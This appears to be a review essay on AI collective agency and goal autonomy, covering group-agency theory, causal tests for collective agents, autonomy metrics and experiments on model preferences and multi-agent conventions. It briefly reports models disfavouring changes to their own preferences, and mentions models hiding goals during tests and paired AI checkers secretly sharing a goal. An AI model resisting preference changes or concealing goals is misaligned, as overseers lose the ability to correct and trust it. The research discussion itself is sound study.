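Suppose an instance shuts itself down so that another copy can use its chips. If the individual is the instance, it has sacrificed itself. If the individual is the model, it has lost nothing. If the individual is the system, it has moved resources from one task to another. A researcher looking for self-preservation could therefore report opposite findings from the same event, depending on which one they treat as the individual.

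Instances of one model also have different histories. Two copies may start out identical, but if one spends Saturday repairing a fault, it will recognise the fault on Sunday and the other won't. Whether to study the model or the instance depends on what we want to know. A developer who wants to predict how copies will respond to a new kind of request should study the model, while someone investigating a deleted file has to find the instance that deleted it.

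AI researchers have mostly avoided this problem by studying one model at a time. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) distinguishes two assumptions behind this habit, that intelligence belongs to individuals rather than groups and that researchers should measure it by having individuals work alone. Most benchmarks are based on both assumptions. *Artificial intelligence versus collective intelligence* (Halpin, 2025) traces the habit to the autonomous individual of Locke and Kant, and objects that a language model is a statistical model of what huge numbers of people have written on the web. That is a good reason not to give the model sole credit for its knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model can't act as an individual, since people also learn their language from others.

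The habit of treating intelligence as a property of an individual agent may be weakening. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) compares superintelligence with large human organisations instead of single people, and describes large collectives of AI agents as one route to it. Legg and Hutter, who earlier defined intelligence in terms of an individual agent, co-wrote the paper. It also calculates that if computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, continued to grow tenfold a year for a decade, people could run ten billion instances for every one they can run today. It would then matter a great deal whether those instances were ten billion agents or one.

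### Companies as artificial intelligence

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) suggests that a group agent can be thought of as an AI system whose hardware is social. A company takes in information from many sources, combines it, updates its view of the world and acts, much as a robot does. The robot does this with electronic parts, and the company does it with people following procedures. A swarm has electronic members, but it also needs something like a company's procedures to connect them.

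According to List, cooperation isn't enough to make a group an agent. Workers on strike may share an intention and achieve something together, but the agents are still the individual workers. We have a provisional reason to think a group is an agent only when we can't explain what it does without treating it as one. This resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test, which counts something as an agent if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals. Dennett holds that passing the test is what makes something an agent, while List takes it only as good evidence that the thing really has beliefs and goals and acts on them.

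A company consists of people, which is why List and Pettit need the discursive dilemma to show that its views can differ from those of its members. List points out that people don't make up an AI system in this way. They only cause it to exist, as parents do a child, and we don't usually hold parents responsible for what their adult children do.

A swarm consists of its instances, as a company consists of its staff, and owes its existence to its developers, as a child does to its parents. A sceptic can therefore say either that the swarm's conduct is nothing more than the conduct of its instances, or that the swarm only does what its developers arranged. Answering one objection does not answer the other. List thinks AI systems could become even more autonomous than companies because, once running, they may need no human participation. Such a swarm would be independent of people but would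 still depend on its instances.

### Three kinds of AI group

Imagine three groups of AI agents:

- **Copies of one model.** A charity starts a hundred instances and tells each of them to remove duplicate entries from its list of donors. They share a message board.
- **Negotiating models.** A dairy, a haulier and a supermarket each use a different model to agree on a delivery time. The dairy wants midnight, the supermarket wants six in the morning, and the haulier wants to make only one trip.
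- **An orchestrator with workers.** A user asks one instance for a report on river pollution. That instance, the orchestrator, plans the report and gives each of several workers one river to investigate.

The accounts of autonomy discussed so far suggest four questions about each group, although no single account covers all four. The first is at what level the goal is set, which goal autonomy depends on. The second is at what level the goal can be revised, which De Haan's idea of control makes important. The third, suggested by Lewis-Martin's idea that different members can fill the same position, is whether the goal survives when members are replaced. The fourth is whom the group is independent of, since this could be outsiders or its own members.

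| | Copies of one model | Negotiating models | Orchestrator with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The charity, in every copy's instructions | The group, within limits that the companies set | The user sets the main goal, and the orchestrator sets the workers' tasks |
| Who can revise it? | The charity, for all copies at once; each copy only for itself | The models, if they all agree | The user, and to some extent the orchestrator |
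| Does it survive new members? | Yes, because new copies get the same instructions | Only if a new model accepts the agreement | Yes with new workers; with a new orchestrator, only if the plan is on file |
| From whom is the group independent? | From the charity while nobody is watching, but hardly from the copies | From any one company's wishes, but not from all three companies | From the user between instructions, but not from the orchestrator |

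The copies' goal survives replacement only because every copy already has it. A better experiment would start a new copy without instructions and let it read only the message board. If it began removing duplicates, it would have learned the goal from the board. That goal would still be the charity's. But the copies might also have developed a custom that nobody ordered, such as merging the records of married couples. If new copies adopted this custom from the board and would not have thought of it alone, it would belong to the group in a way that the charity's instruction doesn't.

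The negotiating models might settle on four in the morning, a time none of the companies asked for, just as the charity's trustees adopt a purpose none of them wanted. But if each model can veto a change, the group has little control over its goal by de Haan's standard. It would have more control if the models agreed to settle future changes by majority vote, though the companies could still cancel the arrangement. The models may also be just three agents with a bargain, rather than a group agent. There would be stronger evidence of a group agent if the haulier withdrew and the others looked for a new one to keep the group's timetable going.

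A system in which an orchestrator directs workers looks most like a single individual, but the workers could steer the orchestrator without giving it orders if it reads only their summaries, as civil servants can steer a minister by writing her briefings. To test for control in each direction, a researcher could alter the summaries and see whether the plan changes, then alter the plan and see whether the workers' behavior changes.

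### A causal test for a collective agent

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) build a formal test on such interventions. Like Dennett, they count a group as an agent if treating it as rational and goal-directed predicts its behaviour.

The test compares two models of the same situation. A detailed model describes each member's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, and how those policies respond to one another. A simpler model replaces some or all of the members with a single agent. A kind of dictionary translates actions, outcomes and interventions from the detailed model into the simpler one. The simpler model is valid if, for every intervention that the dictionary covers,

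translation of (outcome in the detailed model) = outcome in the simpler model of (translated intervention)

The equation compares all possible outcomes and their probabilities. This means someone who knows only the simpler model must be able to predict what happens when somebody changes part of the system, as well as when nobody interferes.

The simpler model must also contain a real agent. Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent as something whose policy is rational, by some chosen standard, in every circumstance the model allows. Their usual standard is best response, which means choosing the policy with the highest expected utility given everyone else's policies. This definition alone is too easy to satisfy, because even a rock meets it if every outcome is assigned the same utility for the rock. They therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if a change in circumstances can change its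 policy.

Their main example is an actor–critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Suppose a robot reaches a charging station 20 per cent of the time when it goes left and 70 per cent of the time when it goes right. It gets a reward 90 per cent of the time at the station and 10 per cent of the time elsewhere.

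- Left: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
- Right: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

An accurate critic outputs these numbers, so the actor goes right. If a programmer swaps the two reward probabilities, the numbers become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor goes left. The critic tries only to predict accurately, and the actor tries only to get a high prediction, so neither aims at reward. But Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version of the system, a single agent that maximises reward would make the same choices under every such change. The whole system has a goal that neither part has, but that goal is not autonomous because the programmer defined the reward.

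They also prove that, roughly, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if its members' policies stay the same whatever happens to the rest of the system. This holds only if the simpler model doesn't merge situations that the members treat differently. The simulated birds that Wheeler describes follow the same three rules whatever anyone does to their surroundings, so the flock isn't a non-trivial agent, even when it seems to turn with a purpose.

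This result is harder to apply to language models. Once training ends, a model has a fixed rule for turning one text into another, yet it behaves differently when its instructions describe a new situation. A researcher could treat this as a new policy or as the old policy with a new input, and the choice may decide whether the result applies. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss groups of language models but don't test any. They hope such results will one day help show that two AI systems meant to check each other are not secretly working towards a common goal.

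### Countries and dictators

Real groups rarely behave exactly like one agent, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how close a group comes. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen benefits from her own country's pollution, up to a point, and suffers from the world's total. They change the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and then try to predict each country's pollution by treating the country as one agent with its own preferences. They compare these predictions with a baseline that always predicts the original level of pollution.

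| How each country decides | Prediction error | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It maximises its citizens' total benefit, with payments that reward honest voting | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| It adopts the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| It lets a randomly chosen citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first method had to do well because the citizens' utility functions add up to a function of the same form as the simpler model's. The remaining error comes from the neural network that learned the translation. The median vote's success is more informative because nothing guaranteed it.

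The random dictator does badly on the test because nobody can predict who will be in charge. If the dictator were permanent, the country's pollution would always maximise one person's utility function, so the simpler model would fit perfectly. The test would correctly find that the country acts like one agent, but it wouldn't reveal that the agent is really the dictator. An orchestrator whose workers always obeyed would pass for the same reason. The test can therefore show that a group acts as a unit, but not that its members have any independence.

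A group can also fail the test even though its members want the same thing. Suppose two instances must each choose an old or a new file format. The result is worth 2 if both choose the new format, 1 if both choose the old one, and 0 if they differ. If both currently use the old format, neither can improve the result by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick the new format, so the two instances aren't one agent by the best-response standard.

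The two copies would be one agent if each assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, because both would then pick the new format. Copies of one model might naturally reason this way, since each can expect the other to think as it does. Jørgensen and colleagues leave most such standards of rationality to future work, but their example shows that whether two copies are one agent can depend on how they reason about each other, even if they share every goal.

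### An autonomy profile

The causal test does not measure how independent a group is of the people who run it. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) tries to measure independence from people, but only for one agent at a time. It compares each AI agent with its human supervisor and gives the agent four scores between 0 and 1.

| Kind of autonomy | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
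| Epistemic | 1 − (information shared by the agent's and supervisor's beliefs ÷ total information in the agent's beliefs) | 0 if the supervisor's beliefs fully determine the agent's |
| Executive | 1 − probability that the agent takes an action the supervisor would approve | 0.25 if the supervisor would approve three actions in four |
| Evaluative | Distance between the agent's and supervisor's utility functions ÷ greatest possible distance | 0 if they value every outcome equally |
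| Social | Conversations the agent starts ÷ (those it starts + those a human directs + 1) | 0.6 if it starts six and a human directs three |

Executive autonomy is fairly close to operational autonomy, though it measures approval rather than time. Evaluative autonomy differs from goal autonomy more than it seems to, because it measures disagreement and ignores where a goal came from. An agent that worked out its own goals and came to agree with its supervisor would score 0, while an agent that a competitor had programmed to sabotage the supervisor's work would score highly. Epistemic autonomy has a similar problem. An agent and a supervisor who read the same thermometer will share beliefs about the temperature, even though neither gets those beliefs from the other.

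Tibebu and Shemtaga score a collective by taking a weighted average of each AI agent's four scores, multiplying it by a number that reflects how many other participants the agent can influence, and averaging the results. In their hypothetical hospital, three AI agents have weighted scores of 0.605, 0.505 and 0.560, and the collective's score is 0.376. This score measures how independent and well connected the members are, but not whether the group is autonomous as a unit, so a market of trading programs could score highly without ever deciding anything together.

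Tibebu and Shemtaga use the profile to argue that, beyond a certain level of autonomy, responsibility for an outcome can't be fairly divided among individuals. They set four conditions for a fair division. Only those who helped cause the outcome can be responsible for it. Nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome. At least one person or AI agent must have a substantial share. The shares must add up to 1.

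The argument concerns feedback loops that include both humans and AI agents. For each AI agent in such a loop, they multiply executive autonomy by epistemic autonomy, and call the lowest result Λ. They claim that nobody in a loop can foresee the outcomes peculiar to it with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the smallest loop has k members, their shares add up to at most k(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever

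Λ > 1 − 1/k

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. The trading system in one example has a Λ of 0.621, just below it. If Λ rose to 0.70, each of the three members could bear at most 30 per cent of the responsibility, leaving 10 per cent that nobody could bear. Without a loop of this kind, the theorem doesn't apply, however autonomous the agents are.

The theorem assumes that each AI agent mixes a policy that follows human wishes with a policy of its own, that feedback settles to a single stable result, and that participants can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if they affect it. The last assumption is doubtful, because a weather forecaster can foresee a storm without affecting it.

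The proof also appears to have a gap, because the main argument ignores how common an outcome is, although an appendix accounts for it. If a trading system loses a little money on 95 days out of 100, anyone can predict tomorrow's loss with 95 per cent confidence, even without understanding its programs. The threshold therefore seems unproven for outcomes that happen often. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated collectives. They acknowledge that this shows their calculations are consistent, not that real systems fit the model.

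Even a sound theorem would not show that the group was autonomous, because sometimes no one is responsible for the harm a stampede causes, and a crowd has no goals of its own. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions of participants instead. This might be fairer, but it would not settle whether any coalition is an agent.

### Synergy

Averaging the members' scores misses anything that exists only in their combination. Measuring synergy can reveal it, and researchers have done this in groups of language models. In the simplest example of synergy, agents A and B each toss a fair coin and write down 0 or 1. The group acts only if the two numbers differ, a rule known as exclusive-or.

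| A's number | B's number | Group's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (does nothing) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 (acts) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 (acts) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 (does nothing) |

Before seeing either number, an observer has an even chance of guessing what the group will do, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Suppose she sees that A wrote 0. The group will act if B wrote 1 and do nothing if B wrote 0, so her chance of guessing correctly is still even, and A's number alone gives her 1 − 1 = 0 bits of information. The same is true of B's number. If she sees both, she knows what the group will do, so together they give her 1 − 0 = 1 bit, all of which is synergy.

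Most rules produce less. Suppose the group acts only if both agents write 1, as in the allotment society's rule for buying the greenhouse. Each number alone then carries about 0.31 bits of information about whether the group acts, and the two together carry 0.81 bits, which is 0.19 more than the sum of the separate amounts.

If a group has synergy, an observer can't predict its behavior by studying its members separately. This is a kind of internal independence, but it doesn't establish autonomy. For example, a staircase light may have a switch at the top and another at the bottom, either of which can turn it on or off. We can't tell whether the light is on from the position of one switch without knowing the position of the other. The switches follow an exclusive-or rule, but an electrician chose that rule, and the switches have no goal.

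Autonomy does not require synergy either. Two business partners might discuss every decision until they agree. Either partner's final opinion alone would then be enough to predict what the business will do. Yet the partners might have chosen all of the business's goals themselves and be free to change them.

Suppose two night guards at a museum each toss a coin in private and compare results only when they set off. They take one patrol route if the coins match and another if they differ (an exclusive-or rule), so a burglar who bribes one guard beforehand learns nothing about the route. The guards may have invented this rule, or the museum may have imposed it. A complete record of the coin tosses and routes would look the same in both cases, as would the synergy. To tell the difference, an observer could give the guards a good reason to change the rule, then see whether they change it and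 whether the museum can stop them.

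## Experiments on whether more capable models have goals of their own

An observer could find out who chose the museum guards' rule by asking the guards or reading the museum's instructions. Finding out who chose a language model's goals is much harder. Developers train the model to continue an enormous amount of human writing, then train it to give answers they approve of, and then a user gives it a task. Something that looks like the model's own goal could come from the people who wrote the training text, the developers, or the user.

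To show that intelligence leads to goal autonomy, an experimenter would need to find a preference that a model holds consistently and acts on, and that did not come from its users, developers or training text. The preference would also have to be stronger in more capable models because of their capability, not because developers train them differently. Experimenters have mostly tested these conditions one at a time.

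Operational autonomy is easier to study, and it has grown with capability. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), that length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent but hardly changed the trend. These lengths are based on how long people take, not how long the model runs. Still, a model that can finish a three-hour task alone needs less supervision than one that can finish only three-minute tasks. These results don't measure goal autonomy, because METR sets every task and decides what counts as finishing it.

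### Using an ability for a given goal

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, or because it has the ability and doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with this score:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Their experiments take place in a simulated world of toy blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the blocks. It can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement is typically wrong by about a tenth of the block's height, so averaging several measurements gives a better estimate.

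To find out how well each model could measure, Everitt and colleagues separately asked it to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 towers by a builder who made errors of the same size and always used the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose picking blocks at random gives an average tower of 15 cm, the simulated builder reaches 17 cm and the model reaches 16.5 cm. The model's score would be (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that was bad at measuring could still score 1 by doing as well as its measurements allowed.

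Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and then building them. During building, the program had a 20 per cent chance of replacing an action with a random one and a 20 per cent chance of inserting a distracting Wikipedia passage.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without doing so. Models built better towers when urged to "really go for it," but still not as good as their abilities allowed.

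Goal-directedness scores did not simply rise with ability. Two GPT-4 models could build a specified tower almost perfectly when that was their only task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so they got lower scores. But the models that came closest to full marks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were among the newest tested. Eight models are too few to establish a trend in either direction, and newer models have since overtaken all of them.

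A clear trend would still be weak evidence about goal autonomy. Everitt and colleagues point out that the score covers only the goal in the prompt. A model with a low score might be pursuing another goal, such as finishing quickly, which developers may have rewarded during training. A model with a perfect score would be using all its relevant abilities to pursue a goal that somebody else gave it. Similarly, an employee who secretly spent her afternoons writing a novel would score lower than a colleague who only did his job, although she more obviously has goals of her own.

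*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. It uses probes, simple programs that try to read particular information from that activity, to test whether information about the goal is present before and after the model reasons. The agent performed well when the experimenters changed its surroundings without making the task harder, but cues that merely resembled goals could affect its behaviour. This suggests that the surroundings help determine what a model pursues at a given moment. Probes may show that a model represents a goal, but that does not make the goal its own, since a satellite navigation program also represents a destination that the driver chose.

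### What models' mistakes show

If a model had a goal that conflicted with its task, its mistakes should tend in one direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore divide errors into a consistent part, called bias, and an inconsistent part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose two thermometers hang in a room at 20 degrees. One always reads 23. The other reads 17 half the time and 23 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first thermometer's error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0, and the second's is all variance, so its incoherence is 1.

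Hägele and colleagues gave models the same questions at least 30 times each and used versions of this formula suited to multiple-choice answers and software tests. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

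Harder questions take longer, which might explain the result, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent than the shorter ones, although about equally accurate. However, giving models a larger reasoning budget made most of them slightly less incoherent. Long reasoning may therefore be partly an effect of incoherence, since a model that loses track of the problem will often take longer.

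Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but at least as incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to that point, but variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. As size increased, the models seemed to learn the correct target faster than they learned to move towards it consistently.

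The study's hypothesis came from a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), which proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Sohl-Dickstein asked separate groups of people to rank AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence or by coherence, and those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey is weak evidence, partly because the respondents were not a random sample. Anthropic describes them as experts, while Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, says that Sohl-Dickstein sent the survey to his friends. They may have been both. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* adds that the questions mixed at least two ideas of coherence. People may also notice more contradictions in a university than in a beetle because they know more about what universities are trying to do.

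The experiments avoid these problems, but *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* identifies a different problem with them. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a model that almost never makes a mistake can be extremely incoherent if its few mistakes are random. Suppose a small model has an error of 100, of which 50 is variance, and a large model has an error of 10, of which 8 is variance. The large model is more incoherent, at 80 per cent rather than 50, but it is much more consistent overall because its variance is 8 rather than 50.

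The results do count against one prediction. Someone persuaded by the argument from problem-solving might expect the failures of capable models to look increasingly like the steady pursuit of some other end, but on hard tasks they didn't. Inconsistency doesn't rule out goals, though, since a person can want to lose weight and still give up on a diet. Bias doesn't establish goals either, since a model that always gives the wrong date for a battle needn't want the battle to have happened then. A model that hid its goals during tests would also escape detection, and the same critic complains that the study largely assumes this doesn't happen.

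### Preferences between outcomes

An experimenter can also ask models what they prefer, instead of inferring goals from their mistakes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and a group of AIs becoming citizens of Japan. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and reversed the order of the options to account for any tendency to pick one letter.

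They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 2, y has 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. A good fit means that one ranking explains a model's answers across many comparisons.

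The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. The largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, in less than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce them in a quarter. More capable models also tended to value a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results, as the model of a rational agent requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time.

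More capable models gave lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially their strong preferences. This resembles the paper-clip machine protecting its goal, but Mazeika and colleagues stress that the finding doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues studied one-letter answers to hypothetical questions and found more coherence in larger models. Hägele and colleagues studied errors, often after long reasoning, and sometimes found less coherence in larger models. These findings are compatible, because a model can state consistent preferences and still make inconsistent errors.

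### Whether the preferences depend on the question

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested GPT-4o on the same countries with two rating scales. GPT-4o again ranked some nationalities above others on a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side, but it consistently valued all lives equally on a five-point scale with a neutral option.

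*Utility Engineering* contains a partial reply. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model with no preference between two outcomes often picks "A" whichever outcome "A" stands for. They averaged the choices over both orders, which turns this habit into a tie and made the utility functions fit much better. Pure indifference should therefore produce a tie rather than a ranking. But GPT-4o might have a slight leaning that it ignores when it can, or it might have learned in training to say that all lives are equal while favouring some when forced to choose. The two scales can't distinguish these explanations, but they do show that the forced choices alone are poor evidence of what GPT-4o would do when it had other options.

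Smaller changes had little effect on the rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, rephrased the question and placed it after long passages about software. The preferences therefore don't just reflect how the questions were presented, but asking which state of the world a model would prefer is different from making it responsible for bringing one about. A person might rather hear that she had won £30 than that a stranger had recovered from an illness, because strangers recover every day, but that doesn't mean she would let a stranger die for £30.

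### Whether the preferences motivate anything

A preference is more like a goal if it affects behaviour when nobody is asking about it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated the forced choices, with options that were either policies or numbers of lives saved, grouped by nationality, religion or animal species. Rankings fitted to some of the choices correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the others, so these models' preferences were coherent, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for earlier models.

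They then told the models to write competition entries, which included essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Other language models judged which entry was better without knowing what was at stake. Zhou and Ackerman used the same method to test other changes to the prompt.

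| Comparison | How often the first version won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort or no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

An even split would be 50 per cent, so the models' own preferences made no detectable difference. The appeal to make an effort shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. The models also wrote worse entries when the prize would pay for something harmful. This was the clearest sign that they cared about an outcome, but Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes without consulting the models' rankings, and developers had probably trained the models to oppose such causes.

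These results are strong evidence against treating a coherent ranking as a set of working goals, but they don't show that the rankings never matter. Writing quality may be a poor test of whether they do, since a professional translator might do equally careful work for a charity she loves and one she finds dull. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. So a preference may influence which option a model recommends without making it work harder.

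### Where the preferences came from

Even a preference that guided everything a model did might have come from its training. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preference rankings of different companies' models became more alike as the models became more capable. One explanation is that intelligence leads to particular values, which would count against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Mazeika and colleagues suspect a simpler one, that the models learned from overlapping collections of text. More capable models may absorb that text more thoroughly, which would explain why their preferences are more alike.

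To separate these explanations, researchers could train equally capable models on texts that express very different values. If the models arrived at the same preferences anyway, capability would be a more likely cause. If each model's preferences matched the values in its text, the text would be the better explanation, even if larger models matched those values more consistently. The preferences might still be the models' own in that case, but they could no longer be used as evidence that intelligence had produced them.

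Mazeika and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale. They used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly, with members based on United States census data, and recorded how the members voted on pairs of outcomes. Then they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, to give the same answers. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. They designed the training to preserve the model's general language ability, and report that it did. For this model at least, developers could replace many preferences without making it noticeably more or less capable, which is roughly the power de Haan's neuroscientist has over John's intentions.

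## Experiments on groups of AI agents

A developer who replaces one model's preferences may not be able to choose what many copies of it will do together, because the copies react to each other and can settle as a group on something that nobody gave to any of them. Researchers have looked for this in groups of three to a thousand agents.

A group that agrees hasn't necessarily decided anything. Its members may behave the same way because they are similar, or because each copies the others, which is conformity. Either explanation would leave the group with little internal independence, so the experiments are most useful where they can rule one of them out.

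### Conventions that nobody chose

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random and asked each for one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five games but wasn't told that it belonged to a population. To get each letter, the program prompted the model to predict what a player with that history would choose, and treated the prediction as the agent's move. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama.

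Matches were rare at first, but by the fifteenth round every group had agreed on a single letter, except those running Llama 2, the least advanced model, which took longer. Groups of 200 agreed at a similar speed.

The groups agreed partly because the copies were similar. When the whole alphabet was available, most agents began with A, and the groups always ended with A. But when the pool was ten letters without A, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 had no detectable favourite in their first game. Their groups still reached agreement, and different groups agreed on different letters, so the agreement must have come from the games themselves.

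Some letters won more often than others, even in groups whose members began without a favourite. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, and traced it in a simpler game with two letters, M and Q. An agent almost always kept its letter if its first game succeeded and switched if it failed. Neither habit favours M or Q, but a bias towards M appeared in the third game. After one pattern of two failures, agents chose M 84.8 per cent of the time, but when M and Q were swapped in that pattern, they chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. M then turned up in more successful games, which led more agents to repeat it.

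Each agent shares the group's preference for M, in the sense that it reacts unevenly to certain histories, but this shows only once it has a history. An experimenter could give a single copy every possible memory of two games, record its choices, and probably predict which letter a whole population would favour. The group's choice therefore depends on its members' dispositions, though not on their initial preferences, so its independence is limited in the same way as the allotment society's.

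Once a group had agreed on a letter, it kept using it indefinitely unless Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter. If they added enough of these, everyone else switched. It took more of them to overturn a letter that the group was inclined to favour. People also drive on one side of the road mainly because other people do, but Sweden's parliament switched the country from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, although voters had rejected the change in a 1955 referendum. Groups in the naming game have no comparable way to decide to change.

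### Majorities and magnets

In the naming game, each agent sees only its own games. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) instead showed every agent the whole group's opinions and measured how strongly the majority influenced it. They randomly gave each agent one of two opinions, with no reason to prefer either. A program then picked one agent at a time, showed it the other agents' current opinions, and asked it for its own. Each agent had ten turns on average.

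If N₊ agents hold the first opinion and N₋ hold the second, the group's average opinion is

m = (N₊ − N₋) ÷ N

and the probability that an agent picks the first opinion is roughly

P(m) = ½ × (tanh(βm) + 1)

The number β is the majority force. At zero, the agent chooses at random, and at very high values it always joins the majority. For example, a group of 50 that divides 30 to 20 has an m of 0.2. An agent in that group joins the larger side 55 per cent of the time if β is 0.5, 69 per cent if β is 2, and 83 per cent if β is 4. De Marzo and colleagues tested ten models in groups of 50, and the formula fitted all of them except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities.

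Physicists use the same formula in a simple model of a ferromagnet, a material such as iron that can become a permanent magnet. Each atom behaves like a tiny magnet that points up or down. The other atoms pull it into line, and heat knocks it out of line again, so β corresponds to the inverse of temperature. The average direction settles at a value m* for which

m* = tanh(βm*)

If β is 1 or less, the only solution is 0, so equal numbers of atoms point each way. If β is 2, the material settles near 0.96 or −0.96, with about 98 per cent of its atoms pointing the same way.

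Complete agreement requires a stronger pull. Even in a group that agrees, an agent has a probability of about e^(−2β) of breaking ranks when its turn comes. A group of N agents will therefore have about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, which is less than one only if

β > (ln N) ÷ 2

This threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so the pull weakens while the pull needed for agreement increases. Beyond a critical size, a group would take impractically long to agree.

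| Model | Estimated critical size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 agents |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest group tested |

Among the other models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never reached agreement in 20 runs with 50 agents, while Claude 3 Opus always did. De Marzo and colleagues found that critical size rises steeply with a model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects. They also point out that the best models exceeded one well-known estimate of the limit for informal human groups, about 200 relationships.

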